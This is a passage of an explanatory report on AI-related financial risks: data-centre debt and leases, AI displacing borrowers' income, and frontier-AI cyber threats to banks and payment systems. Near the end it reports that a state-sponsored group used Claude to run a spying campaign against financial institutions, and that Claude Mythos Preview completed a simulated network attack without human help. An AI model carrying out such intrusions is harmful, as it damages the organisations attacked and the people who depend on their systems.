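| About $800 billion | Federal Reserve | Debt on the balance sheets of those four companies plus Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle, for any purpose |
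| Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve | Outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing |
| Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve | The same seven companies' leases that have not started, guarantees and contract commitments |
| Over $3 trillion | Bloomberg | Future spending commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items |
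| Over $4 trillion | ECB | Off-balance-sheet commitments of the Fed's seven companies plus Anthropic |
| Over $4 trillion | Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together |

Adding these totals together would count some of the money more than once. If a vehicle issues $10 billion of bonds and a hyperscaler signs a lease whose payments will repay them, the bonds appear in one total and the lease in another. The Fed also warns that its $3 trillion figure is not directly comparable with debt. The figure includes future payments at face value, so a lease at $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although at a 6% interest rate it is worth about $11.5 billion today. It also includes guarantees at their maximum possible cost, though most of them may never cost anything.

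Estimates of AI's share of bond issuance depend on which borrowers and which market they count. The Fed estimates that borrowing for advanced computing rose from less than 6% of investment-grade debt issuance by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. The Bank of England's figure is 8%. The Fed counts many more borrowers, including chip makers, and compares them with a smaller market that excludes banks, which issue many bonds. Both figures are shares of new debt. A bond fund also holds years of older debt, so AI makes up less of its portfolio than of the year's issuance.

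### When the rent no longer covers the loan

Suppose a vehicle borrows $8 billion at 7% to build a data centre and repays it in equal yearly instalments over 15 years. The yearly payment is

$8 billion × 0.07 / (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁵) ≈ $0.88 billion.

If the data centre earns $1.2 billion a year in rent after running costs, it covers the annual debt payment 1.37 times. Lenders call this the debt service cover ratio. If the ratio falls below one, the vehicle can't make the payment from rent alone and must use its reserves, ask its owners for money or default. In this example, the ratio falls below one if rent after running costs drops by more than 27%.

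| Case | Yearly rent | Yearly payment | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.20 billion | $0.88 billion | 1.37 |
| Rent falls by 30% | $0.84 billion | $0.88 billion | 0.96 |
| Interest rate is 9% | $1.20 billion | $0.99 billion | 1.21 |
| Rent falls by 20% and rate is 9% | $0.96 billion | $0.99 billion | 0.97 |
| Loan lasts six years | $1.20 billion | $1.68 billion | 0.71 |

A lease usually fixes the rent, so a fall in the market price of computing power reduces the vehicle's income only when the lease ends, or when the tenant fails to pay and has to be replaced. A 15-year lease to Microsoft is therefore much safer than a five-year lease to a young AI developer, even if both data centres start with a cover of 1.37.

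The last row of the table shows the effect of the chips' lifespan. A building and its power connection can last for decades, but in 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft both assumed in their accounts that servers last about six years. After six years of a 15-year loan, the vehicle in the example still owes $5.7 billion, more than 70% of what it borrowed. If the lender required full repayment within the life of the chips, the vehicle could not afford the payments at this rent. According to Lichtenberg, the ECB also lists loans that outlast the assets they paid for among the similarities with 2008.

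The six-year case is too harsh, because the loan also pays for the building. Suppose $5 billion of it buys chips and $3 billion buys everything else. Repaying the chip portion over six years and the rest over 15 costs about $1.38 billion a year, which still exceeds the rent. Old chips may also earn rent for more than six years if computing power stays scarce, since customers can use them for less demanding work. Nobody has yet seen how well a large fleet of modern AI chips holds its value through a slump, so a lender who makes a 15-year loan has to guess what the chips will be worth for most of the loan's second half.

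### Who holds the debt

Life insurers and pension funds owe payments decades from now, so they like to hold bonds with similarly long maturities. Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB forum, says European insurers and pension funds are directly exposed to the growing supply of long corporate bonds from hyperscalers because they are "natural buyers" of such bonds. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, a large private credit manager, and so knows this market from the lender's side.

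Investors can lose money on data-centre bonds even if every borrower pays. If a 20-year bond pays 6.5% a year and investors start to demand 7.5%, its price falls by about 10%. An insurer that can wait for repayment does not have to take that loss, but a fund does if it must sell the bond to give its investors their money back.

Bond index funds will buy more of this debt whether or not their investors want it. Unlike a share index, a bond index usually gives the most weight to the companies that owe the most. If technology companies make up 5% of an index and triple their debt while everyone else's stays the same, their weight rises to about 14%. Funds that track the index must then lend them more. Arise News reports that an ECB blog post raised this problem for the euro market, along with the possibility that technology companies will compete with other borrowers for money. Large technology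 companies had sold about €40 billion of bonds in European markets by September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Le Big tech affollano i mercati Ue* (2026).

For now, these bonds raise the average credit quality of a European portfolio. The ECB blog post notes that hyperscalers often have ratings of AA- or higher, while most corporate borrowers in the euro area are in the A to BBB range. It adds that the ratings may depend on assumptions about revenue growth and leverage that turn out to be wrong. Some investors seem to share this concern, because the extra yield they demand on hyperscalers' bonds has risen relative to other corporate bonds.

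The riskier debt has different owners. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (US funds that lend mostly to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles. Even a fairly small holding can badly hurt a life insurer. Suppose an insurer has $8 billion of equity and $100 billion of assets, a tenth of which is data-centre debt. If that debt loses a fifth of its value, the insurer loses $2 billion, or a quarter of its equity. A pension fund has no shareholders to absorb the loss, so it falls on employers, workers or pensioners.

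Spreading loans across many data centres reduces risk less when they share a tenant. EnterpriseAM puts OpenAI's long-term computing contracts at more than $1.4 trillion, about 28 times the company's annualised revenue in November 2026. OpenAI will make the payments over many years and may renegotiate some of them. But an insurer that has lent to ten data centres with OpenAI as the main tenant has one large exposure to OpenAI, which it may record as ten small exposures to ten vehicles.

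Banks buy hyperscalers' bonds, make construction loans and provide credit lines to financing vehicles, as PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tap Private Credit to Fuel AI Growth* reports. They also lend to private credit funds, which lend to software companies as well as data centres. The Fed puts the largest US banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion, but that figure includes loans to the technology giants and to electricity companies.

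In May 2026 the ECB tested how a severe global shock to private credit markets would affect euro area institutions. Direct losses were limited. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that the larger losses came when the shock spread to shares, high-yield bonds and leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt). Asia Business Daily reports that pension funds would lose an estimated 5–6% of their total assets. The test covered all private credit, so it doesn't estimate the losses from an AI correction, but it suggests that a pension fund can't measure its risk by counting only its data-centre loans.

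### Why the lenders may be safe

The Fed expects that investment in data centres may soon outpace investment by the telecoms companies that laid too much cable in the 1990s, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's findings. Those companies had little income of their own, but hyperscalers had enough cash coming in that they needed little debt until 2026. Microsoft and Alphabet together earned about $234 billion in their 2025 financial years. At that rate, their profits would repay everything that all seven companies in the Fed's sample owe on their balance sheets in less than four years. As long as hyperscalers honour their leases, most lenders get paid even if AI disappoints.

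That defence is strong for debts that a hyperscaler has promised to cover, though it is weaker than it was a year ago. The Next Web reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. They could reverse this by building less, but leases and take-or-pay contracts limit how fast they can cut. The defence doesn't apply to debts that depend on a young AI developer, on the resale value of chips or on a tenant's decision to renew.

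There is also a good case that banks could absorb losses on this debt. The Fed describes the US banking system as sound, and the ECB found that euro area banks have little direct exposure. If the largest US banks lost a tenth of their $1 trillion exposure, they would lose $100 billion, a very bad result for loans mostly to strong companies. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after hypothetical losses of about $550 billion. However, that test assumed a deep recession, and an AI slump severe enough to cost banks $100 billion would probably cause losses on other loans too.

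The companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026, before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. This is evidence that a sharp fall in AI share prices need not cause a credit crisis. But the fall lasted only days, and debt problems take longer to appear because tenants keep paying rent until they run out of money.

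Nervous lenders could also harm the economy, without losing much themselves, if they stopped funding new projects. Developers that rely on them would have to stop building, and hyperscalers may cut their budgets to protect their credit ratings. The four largest hyperscaler budgets for 2026 equal more than 2% of US GDP, although part of the money buys foreign equipment or pays for data centres abroad. Builders, electricians and equipment makers would lose work within months, even though the loans for finished data centres might still be repaid on time.

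## When AI succeeds and borrowers lose their income

Some lenders could lose money because AI succeeds, unlike lenders to data centres, who lose money if AI earns less than they expected. Before a bank makes a 30-year mortgage, or a fund lends to a software company, it checks the borrower's income, a process called underwriting, and assumes that most of that income will continue. If an AI product then takes the software company's customers, or does the homeowner's job for less, the borrower has to repay the same debt from a smaller income.

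Financial trouble can spread between business and household borrowers. A company that loses customers lays off staff, some of whom have mortgages, and the businesses where those workers spent money lose customers too. Other people may become richer at the same time, but that helps a lender only if they owe it money.

### Expected loss on a pool of mortgages

Lenders estimate how much they will lose with a standard formula:

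expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × amount lent.

Loss given default is the share of the loan that the lender fails to recover. For a mortgage, it depends mainly on what the house sells for.

Suppose a bank has made 10,000 mortgages of $400,000 each on houses that cost $500,000, so the pool is worth $4 billion. When the bank repossesses a house, it ends up with 25% less than the market value, because of legal costs, repairs and the need to sell quickly. If house prices have not changed, it recovers $375,000 and loses $25,000, or 6.25% of the loan. With 0.5% of borrowers defaulting in a year, the expected loss is

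0.005 × 0.0625 × $4 billion = $1.25 million.

Now suppose AI puts many of these borrowers out of work. Defaults rise to 8% and house prices fall by 30%.

| Case | Defaults in a year | House prices | Loss given default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.5% | Unchanged | 6.25% | $1.25 million |
| More defaults | 8% | Unchanged | 6.25% | $20 million |
| Lower house prices | 0.5% | −30% | 34.4% | $6.9 million |
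| Both | 8% | −30% | 34.4% | $110 million |

If the bank earns 2% a year on the pool after paying for its own funding, it has $80 million to set against losses. That easily covers either problem alone, but not both together. The two problems tend to occur together, because people who lose well-paid jobs in the same city have to sell their houses at the same time, to buyers who worry about their own jobs. Spreading loans across many cities helps little if one AI model can do the same office job in all of them.

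### Citrini's scenario

The best-known account of this channel is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. CitriniResearch, an investment research firm founded in 2023, published the essay on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, who had proposed the idea. It is written as a memo from June 2028 and described in its preface as "a scenario, not a prediction".

The loss of income starts with falling software prices. A competent programmer with an AI coding agent can copy the core of a mid-sized software product in weeks. Customers can use that threat to negotiate lower prices without writing any software. One procurement manager tells a supplier that AI could replace its product and gets a 30% discount. Client layoffs also reduce income because software companies charge by the number of users. A client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences.

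The software companies respond by laying off staff and spending part of the savings on AI, and other employers of office workers do the same. In the essay's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total costs have fallen even though its AI budget has quadrupled. A weaker economy therefore doesn't slow AI spending, because companies under pressure have even more reason to replace staff with AI. Meanwhile, consumers' AI agents search for the lowest price, which takes business from delivery apps, travel sites, estate agents and card companies.

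Consumers then spend less. According to the essay, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all US consumer spending, and many of the people losing their jobs are in this group. They live on savings for two or three quarters, so the damage appears late in the statistics. Colleagues who still have jobs save more in case they are next. In the essay's scenario, the United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

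Private credit lenders take losses next. Private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, bought many software companies on the assumption that subscribers would keep renewing. The essay's main example is Zendesk, a real customer-service software company that two private equity firms bought in 2022 for $10.2 billion, including $5 billion of private credit. In the scenario, AI agents resolve customers' problems without Zendesk's software, the company breaches its loan terms in 2027, and lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar, a loss of $2.1 billion. Life insurers hold a lot of similar debt, partly because the big private credit managers own insurers. When regulators demand more capital against this debt, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market.

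In the memo's scenario, the strain reaches the $13 trillion US mortgage market last. The borrowers have excellent credit records and made 20% down payments, so the loans were sound when the banks made them. By June 2028, house prices have fallen over the year by 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, and more borrowers are missing payments in areas with many technology and finance workers. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. There is still no full mortgage crisis, and arrears remain well below their 2008 level. But according to the memo, the fall in shares could reach 57% if the mortgage market cracks.

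### Would the mortgage lender lose money?

The essay describes a product manager who loses a job that paid $180,000 a year, searches for six months and then drives for Uber, earning $45,000 a year. If her mortgage took 30% of her old salary, the payments are $54,000 a year, which is $9,000 more than her new income before tax.

She can't keep the house on that income, but her lender may still get all its money back. At a 6.5% interest rate, payments of $54,000 a year support a 30-year loan of about $710,000. With a 20% down payment, the house cost about $890,000. If she sells it soon after prices fall 11%, the worst fall in the scenario, and pays 6% in selling costs, she receives about $745,000. She can then repay the loan, but she loses most of her down payment. House prices would have to fall by about 15% before an ordinary sale left the lender short. If she waits until the lender repossesses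 the house, however, it could lose more than $100,000 even after an 11% fall.

Borrowers who bought years ago are better protected because they have repaid part of the loan and their houses have usually risen in value. The danger is greatest for people who bought recently, at high prices, in cities that depend on jobs AI can do.

A 75% pay cut is also extreme. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in the 1980s and found lasting earnings losses of about 25%. After a 25% cut, the product manager would earn $135,000 and the mortgage would take 40% of her pay. That would be uncomfortable but often manageable, especially with a partner who works. AI could be worse than a factory closure if it lowers the value of a whole occupation, because she could not find similar work at another company. But the mortgage link holds only if pay cuts are much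 deeper than displaced workers have usually suffered, or if house prices fall much further than in the essay.

### Would the whole economy spend less?

The essay's argument that layoffs would lead to recession is weaker. It attributes about 75% of discretionary consumer spending to white-collar workers, and assumes that a 2% fall in their employment cuts total discretionary spending by 3–4%. If the 2% who lose their jobs are average earners and stop all discretionary spending, the direct loss is only 2% of 75%, or 1.5%. The rest must come from layoffs concentrated among the best paid, or from people who still have jobs cutting back because they fear losing them.

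Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply within days. Its strategist Frank Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Flight also argued that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, and that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now. That demand, he said, would raise the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks.

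The point about computing power is right in principle, but the limit could be a long way off. In the essay, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month. That price would have to rise 75-fold to match her salary. However, a $200 subscription may not cover the real cost of so much work, and nobody knows what a year of it would cost at scale. The evidence on adoption is mixed. EconoTimes, summarising ECB research from November 2026, reports that only about 20% of EU enterprises used any AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year. On Anthropic's Claude.ai, the share of task-oriented conversations in which users handed over the work, rather than getting help with it, rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025.

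Citadel's more basic objection is that income doesn't disappear when a company replaces staff with AI. The company that cuts its wage bill by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI pays that $15 million to its AI supplier. The other $15 million goes to customers as lower prices or to shareholders as higher profits. Whether total spending falls depends on how much of this money the supplier, customers and shareholders spend.

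Suppose the workers used to spend 90% of the lost pay ($27 million). The AI supplier spends 80% of its $15 million ($12 million) on staff, electricity and equipment. The company passes half of its saving to customers, who spend 90% of it ($6.75 million), and the other half to shareholders, who spend 20% ($1.5 million). Total spending then falls by $6.75 million. If the company invests the shareholders' half instead, spending falls by only $0.75 million. A recession therefore requires those who gain to save a lot and invest little. The essay describes companies investing heavily in AI, which works against its conclusion.

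In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman could think of no case in which a technology caused a financial crisis by disrupting an industry. Streaming wiped out video rental shops without causing a recession, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused one only when it ended. Krugman allowed that AI could be an exception if the companies and workers who lose from it have a lot of debt, because they may then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence that this was so.

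That exception deserves more attention than Krugman gave it, because software companies owned by private equity have a lot of debt. American households look safer, since debt payments took about 11% of their after-tax income in 2025, compared with nearly 16% in 2007. But this is an average, and a recent home buyer in San Francisco may owe far more relative to income.

Governments and central banks would also respond. Interest rate cuts would not make the displaced workers' old jobs valuable again, which is why the essay expects them to help little, but they would still reduce some borrowers' payments and support house prices. Unemployment benefits or direct payments would replace some of the lost income. Central banks would also have more freedom to cut rates than in an AI correction at a time of high inflation, since cheaper production and weaker spending both hold prices down. The essay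 is more convincing about speed, since a legislature might take a year or two to agree on a new kind of payment, while a mortgage lender starts to act after a few missed instalments.

The replies by Citadel and Krugman are persuasive about recession but much less persuasive about loan losses, because total income can rise while the people who owe money become poorer. Lichtenberg also describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period of early British industrialisation when output per person rose but wages stagnated. If that happened again, lenders who rely on borrowers' wages for repayment could lose money even as the economy grew. Owning AI shares might offset some of those losses if AI companies keep the profits.

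### What the market's reaction shows

Investors were already nervous about software. In one week around the start of February 2026, the software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost about $830 billion of market value, by Reuters' count, after Anthropic released tools that let its AI agent do legal and other office work.

Citrini published its essay on a Sunday, and the next day the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell by about 800 points, or less than 2%. Krugman thought the essay "may have played a role", and Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the dip as possibly the first caused in part by a self-published work of fiction. The fall also had other possible causes. The Supreme Court had just ruled against most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had announced new ones, and investors feared an American attack on Iran.

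Individual share prices are better evidence of the essay's influence. American Express and DoorDash, which the essay names as victims of AI agents, each fell by more than 5% that day, and tariffs can't easily explain why a food delivery app did so much worse than the market. The essay contained no new facts about either company, so its effect suggests that investors had no settled view of what AI would do to existing businesses and could be swayed by a vivid story. One-day falls of a few per cent don't show that the story is true or how many borrowers would default.

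Bond markets in late 2026 also differed from the essay's scenario, in which US bond yields start to fall around then because investors expect weak spending. Long-term bond yields were instead rising, which the European Central Bank attributed to inflation and worries about public debt. The energy shock behind much of that inflation could have been masking some weakness in demand, but there was no sign of a collapse.

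### Jobs and pay so far

Lenders most need to know whether people in jobs exposed to AI are losing income. In *AI and the US labour market*, ECB economists Moder and Pommer (2026) sorted American occupations by how easily AI could substitute for the worker. The high-risk group included economists and graphic designers, while the low-risk group included electricians and high school teachers. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations and grew by 13% in low-risk ones. After adjusting for differences between industries, they found that employment in high-risk occupations had grown by about 15 percentage points less, and that the gap had widened faster since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

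AI probably did not cause all of that gap. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and covers the pandemic, and it measures which jobs AI could do without controlling for whether employers had adopted it. Moder and Pommer also cite a 2026 paper by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the jobs most exposed to generative AI had often moved to remote work. That move could itself have changed how companies hire.

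Several studies found little or no harm to workers. Moder and Pommer found no significant effect on wages and called the evidence on total employment inconclusive. They also cite Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic, who found no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. In Europe, according to eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now*, ECB economists found that AI's overall effect on jobs at the firms using it had so far been positive. Only 15% of those firms gave lower labour costs as a reason for using AI, but firms that invested in AI to cut jobs did cut them.

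The findings on wages and unemployment are less reassuring than they look, because neither measure would show the income that Citrini's product manager lost. Once she drives for Uber, she counts as employed, and her low pay no longer enters the average for product managers. Researchers would have to follow the same people from job to job to see the loss. Moder and Pommer cite one study that comes close, by Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers on a large online platform got less work and earned less in occupations strongly affected by generative AI.

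There is more evidence of harm to junior workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in US payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Few people of that age have a mortgage. If employers mostly stop hiring juniors and keep experienced staff, landlords and student lenders would notice first, and mortgage lenders years later, when there were fewer first-time buyers. Citrini's scenario depends on layoffs reaching well-paid mid-career workers, and as of late 2026 the studies had not found that on a large scale.

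### Loans to software companies

The essay's concern is easiest to check in private credit, because lenders report defaults every quarter. Estimates of how much they have lent to software companies depend on what is counted. In November 2026, Tony Yoseloff, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner, said about a third of US private credit loans in the past few years had gone to software, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. Software makes up more than 20% of many funds' portfolios, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis. In the essay, executives at large managers cite 7–13%, but as a share of all the assets they manage, which include much besides corporate loans.

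Private credit defaults rose in 2026, reaching a record 6.3% in August, according to Noto (2026), in *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector*. Software companies were not responsible for the rise. *美國私人信貸違約率攀升至6.3%創紀錄 惠譽示警風險擴大* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same data from the rating agency Fitch, gives a default rate of 9.9% in both healthcare and manufacturing, while the rate in software fell from 1.2% in July to 0.6% in August, the lowest of any sector. Fitch counts a default even when a lender only loosens the terms or extends a struggling borrower's loan, so a narrow definition can't explain the low software figure. Fitch attributes it to steady cash from subscriptions and software companies' limited need for equipment.

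*Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports similar findings from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey. Defaults rose from 0.8% to 1.5% of the amount lent in the third quarter of 2026, and healthcare was again the worst sector. About 98% of the increase came from breached covenants, which are conditions in the loan contract such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. Lenders often waive these breaches without losing money. The bad loans in The Wall Street Journal's analysis were also mostly to healthcare companies and businesses hurt by oil prices.

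This is strong evidence that AI had not yet caused a wave of software defaults. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because a company can pay interest for years on a loan it will never be able to refinance. Lenders have become more cautious. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, reports fewer loans to software companies owned by private equity. EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026) puts the yield on software loans at more than 13%, up from about 9% earlier in the year. About $65 billion of software debt falls due in 2028 and 2029, and $45 billion of it is rated B- or lower, well below investment grade.

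Suppose a software company earns $100 million a year before interest and owes $600 million. At 9%, its interest bill is $54 million. If it has to refinance at 13%, the bill rises to $78 million, which it can still pay. But if cheaper AI rivals have also cut its earnings by a quarter, it earns $75 million and can't cover the bill. So AI can make a software company default by taking a modest share of its customers, if interest rates are high when the loan falls due. Apollo's *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse* makes the same argument about AI and interest rates, though Apollo may gain if nervous rival lenders pull back and leave it to lend at higher rates.

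Shareholders absorb the first losses. Zendesk's buyers paid $10.2 billion and borrowed $5 billion, so the company could lose half its value before its lenders were at risk. But investors can revise such values quickly, as they have with software shares.

JRJ reports that some investors in private credit have already made several rounds of withdrawal requests, leading some funds to limit how much investors could take out. The requests reflect more than fear of AI, because investors had other reasons to worry, including higher interest rates and the failure of some large borrowers.

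For a diversified asset owner, the direct loss on these loans would probably be small. Suppose a $10 billion pension fund has 8% of its assets in private credit, and a quarter of that is in software. If 30% of those loans default and the fund recovers half the money, it loses $30 million, or 0.3% of its assets. If half its assets are in shares, the scenario's 38% fall in share prices would cost it 19% of its assets. Most of the danger to such a fund therefore comes from the effect the defaults would have on other markets.

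### Mortgages and consumer credit

Household loans showed no clear sign of AI displacement either. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that borrowers were behind on 4.8% of US household debt at the end of 2025, compared with about 12% in early 2010. Mortgage arrears were close to normal and were rising mainly in lower-income areas and areas with falling house prices. If AI were displacing well-paid office workers on a large scale, arrears should rise first in rich areas with many technology and finance jobs.

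The European Central Bank's November 2026 review warns that weaker demand for labour and higher energy costs may strain vulnerable households in the euro area, though it describes housing markets as broadly stable and banks' loan quality as sound. In May, the ECB had linked the risk of losses on mortgages and consumer credit to the cost of living, after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. Energy costs hit poorer households hardest, whereas the strain in Citrini's scenario starts among high earners. A bank that wants early warning of AI displacement should therefore track arrears by borrowers' occupation and their income when they took out the loan, because the national arrears rate could stay normal for a year or more while the bank's best-paid customers use up their savings.

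## Cyber attacks on shared financial infrastructure

A bank with sound loans and plenty of capital may still be unable to pay anyone if its computers stop working. A cyber attack can therefore start a financial crisis before any asset loses value. It can do so within hours, whereas layoffs or a property slump take months to affect lenders.

### How a stopped payment becomes a shortage of cash

Banks pay one another through accounts at the central bank. They keep much less in these accounts than they pay out in a day, because each expects incoming payments to cover most of the outgoing ones. Suppose a bank starts the day with $5 billion, has to pay out $50 billion and expects to receive $50 billion, including $10 billion from one large counterparty. An attack then stops the counterparty from sending payments, though it can still receive them. The bank receives only $40 billion, so if it makes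 all its own payments, it ends the day $5 billion short. The bank is solvent, since the counterparty still owes it $10 billion, but it has to borrow or pay late.

When a cyber attack makes a bank pay late, the banks waiting for its money may have to pay late too. Other banks hold back payments they could afford in case the money they expect doesn't arrive, and this hoarding can stop more payments than the attack did. Employers can't pay wages, and customers who hear that their bank is in trouble withdraw their deposits. If the custodian that keeps a pension fund's securities is offline, the fund can't sell bonds to meet a demand for cash, however many it owns.

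A central bank can usually stop a payment disruption from spreading by lending to banks that run short. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York paying for government bonds as they arrived but unable to pass them on and collect the money. It borrowed about $23 billion from the Federal Reserve overnight, and the wider damage was small. Kotidis and Schreft (2022), in *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, found a similar pattern after a multi-day cyberattack on a technology supplier to US banks. The supplier's customers sent fewer payments, which left other banks short of funds. Those banks used their reserves or borrowed, and the disruption spread no further.

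An attack on a bigger bank could do much more damage. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) uses data on payments between banks to estimate that if one of the five most active US banks could not send payments, 38% of the network would be affected on average. If other banks responded by hoarding cash, the missing payments could exceed two and a half times daily GDP.

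Corrupted records are harder to recover from than an outage. If attackers may have changed account balances, a bank that restarts its systems could pay the wrong people, and its backups may contain the same errors. Staff have to check the records against those of other firms, and until they finish, neither the bank nor its lenders know exactly what it owes. A failure that engineers could repair in hours may therefore stop payments for days or weeks.

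The International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent outages in central payment systems. The euro area's TARGET payment services failed in February 2025, as did the Bank of England's main payment system in 2023. The outages show how much depends on these systems, but both had technical causes and ended within a day, so they do not show how a long attack would unfold.

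### Why one flaw can hit many firms

Competing banks often run the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source software (code that anyone may use and inspect). Suppose each of 20 large banks has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that five or more banks have one in the same year is about 1 in 26,000. If the whole risk comes from a flaw in one program they all use, the chance that all 20 have an outage together is 1 in 50. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a bank that studies only its own record won't notice the difference.

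Until recently, these firms had more time to protect themselves from software flaws. Researchers rarely found serious flaws in widely used software. When they did, they often gave the supplier 90 days to prepare a fix, called a patch, before publishing the flaw. Attackers then needed days or weeks of expert work to exploit it. According to the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026), frontier models can do that work in minutes or hours, and they are likely to find many more flaws. Attackers could then exploit a flaw at many firms before any had installed the patch.

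### Claude Mythos Preview and the warnings of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The organisations were a small group of US technology, security, financial and open-source software firms, according to Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026).

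Adrian and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, confirmed that Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. The ESRB estimated in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the same task would take a person 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 had completed 34% of it on average. But success in a simulation doesn't prove that a model could do the same to a large bank, whose staff watch for intruders around the clock.

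*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If the seven-month estimate is right, other models would have reached the same level by about November 2026 anyway, and Mythos gave banks less time to prepare.

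Financial authorities reacted within days. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, warned that the international monetary system was unprepared, according to the OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026). In May the ECB called major lenders to an urgent meeting. It wanted US banks with access to Mythos to share their findings with European banks without access, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. The same month, Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and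 at lower cost.

The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The ESRB warned that the risk could rise permanently and that no fully effective framework for reducing it yet existed. Also on 7 July, the ECB told the chief executives of the largest euro area banks to assess the threat and submit an action plan by 31 October, as Regulation Tomorrow reports.

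At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, called AI-related cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). ECB president Christine Lagarde used similar words in November, according to *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

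These warnings are not all independent, because Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, Lagarde also chairs the ESRB, and much of the evidence comes from the same few tests by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. Still, officials who usually avoid alarming depositors chose to warn in public, which suggests they took the evidence seriously.

### What attacks have done so far

As of early December 2026, no cyber attack, AI-enabled or otherwise, had caused a systemic financial event. One of the closest cases came in November 2023, when criminals attacked the US brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC and disrupted its settlement of US government bonds. The unit temporarily owed another bank about $9 billion and needed money from its parent, but the bond market kept working.

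Attackers are already using AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. The group got into only a few of them. The security company CrowdStrike, which profits from concern about attacks, found that activity by AI-enabled attackers rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. It also found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network, down from 48 minutes a year earlier.

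Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024, according to a speech by Oakes of the Bank of England. That rise came before Mythos, so AI that capable can't explain it.

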